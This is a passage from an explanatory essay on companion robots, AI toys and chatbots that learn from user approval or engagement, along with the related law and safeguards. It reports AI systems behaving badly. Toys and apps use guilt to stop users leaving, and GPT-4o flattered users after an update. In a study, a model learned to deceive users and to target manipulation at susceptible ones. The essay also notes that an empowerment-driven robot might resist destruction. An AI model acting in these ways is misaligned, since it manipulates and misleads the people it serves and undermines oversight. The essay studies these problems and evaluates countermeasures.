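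A second model, due in December 2026, has a pricklier character, which Sharp (2026) describes as self-assured and "a little gruff". Tokyo Weekender reports that customers had quickly tired of a robot that validated everything they said, though Sharp doesn't give this as the reason for the change. If the magazine is right, owners' feedback changed the robot through Sharp's designers, not through a learning rule. The magazine's report also suggests that constant approval can put customers off, which gives a company some reason to limit it.

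According to Tokyo Weekender, Sharp designed the robot to start out aloof and soften over weeks of daily contact. The gruffness is itself an attachment cue, because an owner may feel he has won the robot over, even though it would have softened for anyone who kept using it. The subscription starts at ¥495 a month.

Casio's Moflin is a furry robot, 18 centimetres long, that chirps and wriggles but doesn't talk. Casio says it converts voices into data stored on the robot, which it uses to recognise the people who speak to it most. Its attachment follows a timetable, with limited emotions on day 1, the first signs of attachment by day 25 and a clear range of emotions by day 50. It displays happiness when stroked and unhappiness when neglected. Moflin is loosely adaptive, since its personality depends on how people treat it, but Casio doesn't describe any score that it is designed to increase.

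The Familiar, a plush robot from the co-founder of the company behind the Roomba, won't be on sale until 2027. Crowe reports in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (2026) that its developers trained its behaviour on thousands of short written scenes. This would teach it how a companion should act, rather than what holds a particular owner's attention. Its personality is also supposed to evolve with its owner, but Crowe doesn't explain what would drive that.

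The clearest examples of commercial robots that learn from approval, rather than from how long people spend with them, are older. When Sony announced a new version of its Aibo robot dog in 2017, it said the dog could detect praise, smiles and petting, and learn which actions made its owner happiest. The makers of Paro, a robot seal used in dementia care, say that it tries to repeat whatever it did just before somebody stroked it. Learning from approval is fairly harmless in a robot pet, since its main purpose is to please its owner.

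The best-documented case of training on engagement is an app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how Chai, a companion chatbot company, trained a model to predict from users' behaviour which replies would keep them chatting. The app then generated several possible replies and sent one that the model scored highly. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

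Sharp's and Casio's descriptions mention nothing like this, and neither does Crowe's article on the Familiar. It could still be happening, since companies don't have to announce how they choose between versions of their software.

### When a child says goodbye

Talking toys for children have had more outside scrutiny. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested chatbot toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four, but one couldn't hold an internet connection. The others were a wheeled robot with a screen (Miko 3), a plush rocket from the company Curio (Grok), and a teddy bear (Kumma).

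All three toys tried to prolong conversations, and two sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving. When one researcher asked "Can I go now?", Miko 3 showed a scared expression, moved as if shaking its head and suggested another activity. When a researcher wanted to play with friends, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok answered one attempt to leave with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. At other times, both toys said goodbye normally.

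Miko 3 also gave out virtual gems for playing every day, and some of its on-screen suggestions led to content that required a subscription of $14.99 a month. Those features must have been planned, but the clingy replies are harder to explain. The researchers couldn't tell whether Miko meant the video to draw children back. They published examples but no counts, so nobody can work out how often a child would have encountered this behaviour.

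Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a Senate hearing and objected to phrases such as "please don't go!"

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the Miko robot was no longer clingy when a user left, and that parents could now turn off its chatbot. So a maker can remove this behaviour, at least after bad publicity. But the director of PIRG's Colorado branch told Denver7, in *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, that it hadn't been difficult to get some toys to try to keep a child playing.

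Memory caused a different problem. Over 30 to 40 minutes, the testers wore down the safeguards of the GoLabs AI Panda until it talked about sex explicitly. Switching the toy off and on didn't reset it, and it could resume a conversation a month later. A small child could therefore continue a conversation that an older sibling had steered toward inappropriate topics, even if the toy doesn't learn from engagement.

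Most parents don't seem to want a toy that acts as a companion. In a poll cited by Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media and technology, 56% said they didn't want one and 22% said they did. Companies may sell companionship anyway because children respond to it, or because parents discover that the toy acts as a companion only after buying it.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues measured how often companion apps, though not toys, try to keep users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they collected replies to 1,200 farewells, 200 from each of six apps, and looked for tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints of something the user would miss, and ignoring the goodbye. Five of the apps used such tactics in 37.4% of replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used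 none.

Training on engagement may not explain the behavior, since Chai, which had published a method for such training, had the lowest rate of the five, though it may have changed its methods since 2023. A language model can also learn clinginess from fiction, where a character who is told "I'm leaving" often objects. Instructions to act as a devoted friend might be enough to bring it out. This may have happened with Character.AI, another companion app, where researchers using child accounts logged 173 instances of "emotional manipulation and addiction", according to ParentsTogether Action (2025). Some bots claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away.

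De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

Whether a learner would adopt these tactics therefore depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a plain goodbye adds 15 seconds to a 20-minute session, and a clingy one adds 14 times as much, or 3.5 minutes. A learner rewarded for minutes would choose the clingy one if it considered only the current session. Now suppose the user has a 1% chance of quitting for good after each session, so the average user stays for 100 sessions. With plain goodbyes, the total is 100 × 20.25, or 2,025 minutes. If clingy goodbyes raise the chance of quitting to 2%, the average falls to 50 sessions and the total to 50 × 23.5,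 or 1,175 minutes. Even a rise to 1.2% would bring the total below that for plain goodbyes.

These numbers are invented, except for the factor of 14, which is the largest effect in the study. They illustrate why a company that measures only session length could end up with a clingier product than one that measures how long people remain customers.

### How approval gets into a robot's speech

A toy that learns nothing from its owner may still behave in ways that other people approved of, because AI companies train their language models on ratings. A toymaker pays to use one of these models and adds instructions about the character it should play. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default when PIRG tested it in 2025, and Tokyo Weekender reports that Poketomo uses the smaller GPT-4o mini. PIRG has found that AI companies do little to police how developers use their models, according to Futurism's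 *Model Behavior*.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

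Before the launch, a small trial had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. That matters for companion robots because memory is one of their main selling points.

Flattery of this kind is the same for every user, but a 2024 experiment found that training on approval can also teach a model to target particular users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed ticket bookings had gone through and, when acting as a therapist, to encourage a simulated recovering addict to take drugs, because the users rewarded those replies.

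The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving well with almost everyone else.

A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose that susceptible users give harmful encouragement a 1 and honest advice 0.3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 0 and honest advice 0.8. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average scores are:

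| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.020 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.790 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 0.804 |

Targeting scores highest as long as the model can tell the users apart, but it beats honesty by only 0.014. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the change, and one who read a hundred random conversations would expect about two bad ones.

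Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn the targeting without anyone programming it. We can't infer from it how often deployed systems do this, because the users were simulated and the model was far weaker than those of late 2026.

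Real people also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make it flatter users more.

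This seems to conflict with the story of Poketomo's owners, who got bored of the robot agreeing with them. People may enjoy agreement in a single conversation but tire of it over months. If so, ratings of short conversations will overstate how much flattery people want from a robot they live with.

### Whether a machine should profess love

Some critics would object to these products even if no company ever trained one on engagement. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Alone Together* (2011) that a machine can only simulate care. In her 2012 talk *Connected, but Alone?*, she described a woman who had lost a child and was confiding in Paro, the robot seal, which seemed to follow what she was saying. Many people found the scene wonderful, but Turkle was troubled because Paro doesn't face death and has no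 experience of life that would help it understand the woman's grief.

Part of Turkle's worry is that if a machine's performance of care feels good enough, families and nursing homes may stop providing real care, and people may start to find one another too demanding. In November 2025, she was among those who endorsed Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), which advises against AI toys (Michigan Public, 2025). The advisory warns that young children may learn to trust a toy the way they trust the people who look after them, since they can't yet tell what is real from what is manufactured.

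The objection is strongest for small children. An adult who buys a Moflin can read on Casio's website that its emotions are simulated, and can enjoy it as people enjoy a novel. A four-year-old can't tell that the emotion is simulated when a robot says "I would feel very sad if you went away", as Miko 3 did in PIRG's tests. Making the machine less agreeable wouldn't answer Turkle. Poketomo's second model may grumble at its owner, but the owner can't hurt its feelings, and it doesn't need anything from them.

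The case for companion robots is that many people have nobody to talk to for much of the day, and comfort can be worth having whatever its source. The best trial evidence concerns Paro, a robotic seal. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to offer Paro, an identical seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents given either seal spent 15 minutes with it three times a week for ten weeks.

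On video, people with the working Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than people who got usual care, though a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the groups. The working Paro did better than the switched-off one only on engagement, in that people looked at it and talked to it more.

That is decent evidence that holding something soft can help people with dementia, but weaker evidence that it needs to be a robot. Turkle's objection doesn't depend on whether the woman with the seal felt better, so the trial can't settle it.

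### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

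The words "aim or effect" matter for learning robots because a robot can shape human feedback without any intent to do so. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. They also give the example of a toy that keeps children interested by praising and rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

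The ban probably wouldn't cover most of the behaviour in this section. A toy that delays a child's departure by three minutes does no significant harm. The older man's companion robot is a harder case. If months of jokes led him to give up his balance exercises and he then had a bad fall, the harm would be serious. But somebody would still have to show that the robot had manipulated him and not just entertained him.

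The Act is much stricter about schools and workplaces, where it bans AI systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. Gordon and colleagues tested a tutor in preschool classrooms that was rewarded when children's faces looked engaged and happy. A tutor like that would very likely be illegal in a European school today. The Commission's guidelines list inferring students' attention and interest as prohibited.

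The ban seems likely to apply to a robot tutor that is rewarded for a child's smiles, even if it doesn't estimate happiness. The Act's introductory text says that merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. But a tutor rewarded for smiles uses them as a sign that the child is enjoying the lesson. Rewarding correct answers would avoid the problem, because answers aren't biometric data. The ban doesn't cover private homes, where the same robot could go on learning from the child's face.

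In the United States, the main rules come from states. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that give humanlike answers in natural language and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if users might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

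An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law regulates what a companion chatbot must disclose, but does not stop its maker from training it on how much time users spend with it.

Legislators have gone further with toys and stopped sales. California has enacted a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. Its starting date is 1 January, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*. New York's governor signed a five-year ban in late 2026 that takes effect 90 days after signing. In Europe, a new toy safety regulation will apply from August 2030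 and add children's mental health to makers' safety assessments.

Retailers have moved faster. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for toys that PIRG had flagged, and Amazon now requires AI toys to be approved before sale. Enforcing such rules may be difficult. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, many of them promoted for children as young as 3 in listings that gave an age range of 16 to 18.

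Both American approaches treat chatbots as the danger, which makes sense for toys that talk to children about dangerous subjects such as knives. But Moflin doesn't speak, and neither will the first Familiar. A robot that doesn't speak could learn which whimper brings its owner back across the room, and California's definition wouldn't cover it because it has no natural-language interface.

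## Objectives and tests that make feedback harder to shape

Laws mostly govern what a robot may do once it is on sale. Before then, its designers can change what earns it reward or which human reactions it learns from, and test whether the change worked.

The example of the older man and his companion robot shows what each proposal would do. As before, he scores exercise 3 and entertainment 2 up to and including his first entertainment session. After that, he scores exercise 1 and entertainment 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the robot's total discounted reward is 47 if it always entertains him and 30 if it always offers exercise.

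### Penalising changes in taste

A designer could penalise the robot for moving a person's preferences away from where they would have gone without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a way to do this for feeds:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The model learns to infer users' preferences and predict how these will change.
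2. Use it to simulate users with a new recommender, and again with one that picks items at random. The random one stands in for having no recommender, so the preferences it produces count as "natural".
3. Train the new recommender on the sum of three scores for each item a user chooses:

   r(current preferences) + r(initial preferences) + r(natural preferences)

A recommender that pleases only the altered user does badly on two of the three terms. The team tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever their feed made convenient:

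| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but the recommendations now rated well by users' initial and natural preferences. These recommenders were trained with full knowledge of how users change. Training with the model learned from records worked nearly as well, but that model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could therefore underestimate the harm. The experiment involved no real people.

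For the companion robot, suppose "natural" means life without the robot, in which the man stays keen on exercise. Always exercising now earns 30 on each term, or 90 in total. Always entertaining him earns 47 + 20 + 20, or 87, so exercise scores higher. But if he came to rate entertainment at 6 instead of 5, entertainment would score higher, by 96 to 90, and the designer would have to give the penalty more weight.

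The choice of baseline matters even more. A robot that picked sessions at random would soon entertain him at least once, and so convert him. If the designer treated that conversion as natural, entertainment would score higher, by about 112 to 74. The designer would therefore need baseline records from households without a robot.

Natural preferences aren't always good either, and Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 comparison of objectives that following them gives up on helping a person improve on what would have happened anyway. They suggest allowing only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. Suppose both versions of the man score a day without the robot at 2.5. The exercise lover rejects constant entertainment and the entertainment lover rejects constant exercise, but both accept a mix with 50% to 62.5% exercise. If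 both scored a day without the robot at 2.7, no mix would satisfy them both, so the robot could only do nothing.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a budget for how far a system may shift someone's preferences, with one limit for each step and another for the total. For instance, the robot might be allowed to shift the man's taste for entertainment by up to two percentage points a week. This allows gradual change, but somebody has to choose the limits and measure what he wants.

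### Removing the path through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the reward that an agent could gain by causing change, rather than penalising the change itself. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action.

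In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent gets no credit for clearing the path, so it takes the long route unless the person falls in for some other reason.

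The companion robot's designer could mark the man's tastes as delicate but not his balance. The robot could then plan months of exercise to make him steadier. With his tastes held at their starting point, exercise earns 30 and entertainment 20, so the robot gains nothing by changing them. A myopic robot couldn't plan months of exercise, and *MONA* (2025) proves that myopic training still leaves an incentive to influence the approval given for the current step.

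The system could still change his taste by accident. If it then based its next decision on his new taste, it would settle on entertainment. An ice-cream agent that sometimes acts at random behaves similarly. After it knocks the person into the river by mistake, it deliberately takes the short route.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated news recommender. Their method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if people's preferences are fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them. It also needs a simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments alone can't isolate these effects over several steps. Finally, it would give a robot no credit for changing preferences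 in beneficial ways, such as teaching someone to love exercise.

### Rewarding what the person can do

Another approach ignores approval and rewards the robot for increasing a person's control over what happens next. Researchers call this control empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed it as a way to help people without guessing their goals. A common measure is

I(a; s⁺)

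which is how much information the person's present action a carries about the later state of the world s⁺. If two equally likely choices reliably lead to two different futures, the measure is 1 bit. If both lead to the same future, it is 0.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) scaled this up to the cooking game *Overcooked*, where the assistant's partner was a program that imitated people. In a cramped kitchen, the partner earned 91 points with an assistant trained on empowerment, 69 with a random assistant and 5 with the 2020 method.

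Real people have since tried a coding assistant trained on a related principle. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained it to complete predictable stretches of code and stop where the programmer's next choice became hard to predict. Of 18 participants, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is encouraging because training an assistant to hold people's attention would do little to reward stopping early. But the study was short and tested a tool for programmers, who already knew what they were trying to build.

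Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power through goals:

power = log₂ Σ C²

Here C is the person's chance of achieving each possible goal, with later success counting for less. Suppose the older man can certainly make tea and phone his sister, but has a 50% chance of managing the stairs and a 50% chance of managing the walk to the shop. Ignoring delays, his power is log₂(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 1.32 bits. If exercise raises both uncertain chances to 90%, his power rises to 1.86 bits. Jokes don't change his power, so the robot would favour exercise. It would still have a reason to tell a joke when he asked, because hearing one is also a possible goal.

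Under this objective the robot gets no reward for laughter, but it could value options more than the man does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who want a child. Having one would limit where they can go on holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

Helping one person can also take control away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander on small simulated grids with movable boxes. Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of layouts, depending on which actions they could take. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up staying on the bystander's goal. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49–96% of layouts, most often when they could freeze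 the bystander.

If the man has a wife, a robot rewarded only for his empowerment might block her route to the kitchen to keep his clear. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the empowerment of both the user and the other person. This helped in about half of the layouts where they tried it, but the user achieved significantly less.

Heitzig and Potham build fairness into their objective by giving most weight to whoever has least power. Their theory predicts that the robot would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about each other if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective on people.

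### Asking after the results are in

A person who rates a robot right away has to guess how things will turn out, and the robot can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Language models supplied the ratings used in training. Two hundred people then used one chatbot or the other to ask about products with hidden features:

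| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't tell the two chatbots apart. Later ones could, because the chatbot had no control over the outcome that people saw.

The companion robot could ask for its rating after a monthly balance test. It would then gain little by congratulating the man on half-finished repetitions. But it would get 12 judgements a year instead of 7,300 reactions, and it would be hard to tell which sessions had improved his balance. Simulated results could arrive sooner, but they would require a good model of how exercise affects his balance.

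Delaying the rating also gives the robot more time to change what the person rating it wants. A balance test corrects his beliefs about the exercises, but if the robot has led him to stop caring about balance, his late rating will reward it for that too. Delayed judgement therefore works best against a robot that only seems helpful. Protecting his preferences would also require a preference penalty or something similar.

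### Choosing which reactions count

Some cheaper safeguards leave the learning algorithm alone and change its data. A designer can combine smiles with a task outcome:

r = (1 − w) × smile + w × progress

Suppose the man smiles in 50% of exercise sessions and 80% of joke sessions, and that exercise scores 1 for progress and jokes score 0. Exercise then gets the higher reward if w, the weight on progress, is above 0.23. If his tastes drift until the figures are 20% and 95%, w has to be above 0.43, so a weight that favors exercise at first can later favor jokes.

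It would be safer to choose the kind of session he gets based on his progress, and to use his smiles to adjust how the robot runs it, such as which music it plays. The robot could still learn to be charming, but not to replace the exercises. The storytelling tutor that improved children's vocabulary also considered both progress and engagement, though it didn't separate them like this.

The judge can also be someone other than the person the robot serves. A physiotherapist who watches recordings won't give a higher rating because the robot has just told them a good joke. The camera should be fixed so that the robot can't choose a flattering angle, and the person the robot serves should set the goals, or the robot will end up serving the physiotherapist. Farquhar and colleagues describe a related technique, decoupled approval, in which the judge rates a different action from the one the robot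 took. The robot might tell a joke while the judge rates the exercise it could have offered, so the joke can't influence its own score.

Finally, software can leave an action unscored when the person doesn't respond to it, as COACH does. In the parking example, only the man's 30 corrections would then count, all of them against the habit. But the robot would learn nothing from a contented person who says nothing. It could occasionally ask for feedback directly, at times set by a random number generator so that it can't learn to ask just after a punchline.

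### A home trial that could catch it

A designer who adopts any of these measures still needs to know whether feedback is rising for the right reason. A trial could find out as follows:

1. Recruit older people who have never owned a companion robot. Test their balance, and record how often they choose exercise over entertainment when a person offers both.
2. Give every household the same robot with the same starting policy. In a randomly chosen half, the robot learns from people's reactions for 12 weeks. In the other half, it responds to people but its policy stays frozen. Don't tell the households which kind they have.
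3. Each week, record the robot's own score and have a researcher phone for a separate rating.
4. At week 12, have a physiotherapist who doesn't know the groups test everyone's balance. Ask for a rating, show people their results and a recording of their exercises, then ask again.
5. Take all the robots away for a month. Remind people of their results, reteach any movements they have forgotten, and repeat the choice test from the beginning.

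The researchers could measure sleep instead of balance for a robot that helps people rest. They should also ask people how much control they feel they have. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which more help from a robot arm improved performance but could reduce people's sense of agency.

Both groups get the novelty and the company, so a difference between them should come from the learning. Compared with the frozen group, each cause of rising feedback would leave its own pattern:

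| Cause | Robot's own score | Rating by phone | Rating after seeing results | Balance | Choices a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It serves people better | Higher | Higher | Higher | Better | Similar, or more exercise |
| It only seems to | Higher | Higher | No higher | No better | Similar |
| It prompts feedback | Higher | No higher | No higher | No better | Similar |
| It has changed people | Higher | Higher | Higher | No better, or worse | More entertainment |

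Real results could be harder to interpret, because a robot may do several of these things at once and its charm might also affect the phone ratings. Turning off its requests for ratings and attention on random days would help isolate the effect of prompting. A change in people's choices isn't necessarily harmful, so the researchers should ask people whether they are glad of it. They would also need a third group with no robot to measure how the robot affects people even when it isn't learning.

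Each learning robot should have its own policy. If they shared one, the trial would test a single learner in many homes, and a second fleet might learn something different.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 16/d²

households. The following table uses effects from earlier studies as a guide:

| Difference to detect | Comparable effect | Households per group |
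|---|---|---|
| 0.8 SD | The gap between the two chatbots' later ratings | 25 |
| 0.4 SD | The average effect of choosing on preferences in laboratory studies | 100 |
| 0.3 SD | A cautious target for this trial | 178 |
| 0.12 SD | The shift in opinions caused by X's feed | 1,111 |

A target of 0.3 standard deviations seems reasonable, since changes in taste may fade during the month without a robot. If a fifth of households dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 450. That is large for this field, but a small trial could miss feedback shaping or find it where there is none. Three of the four patterns in the table require that balance did not improve. With 178 households in each group, a result of no difference would rule out a benefit of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. With only 25 in each group, the benefit could still be as large as 0.55, and the researchers might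 wrongly conclude that a useful robot had shaped its feedback.
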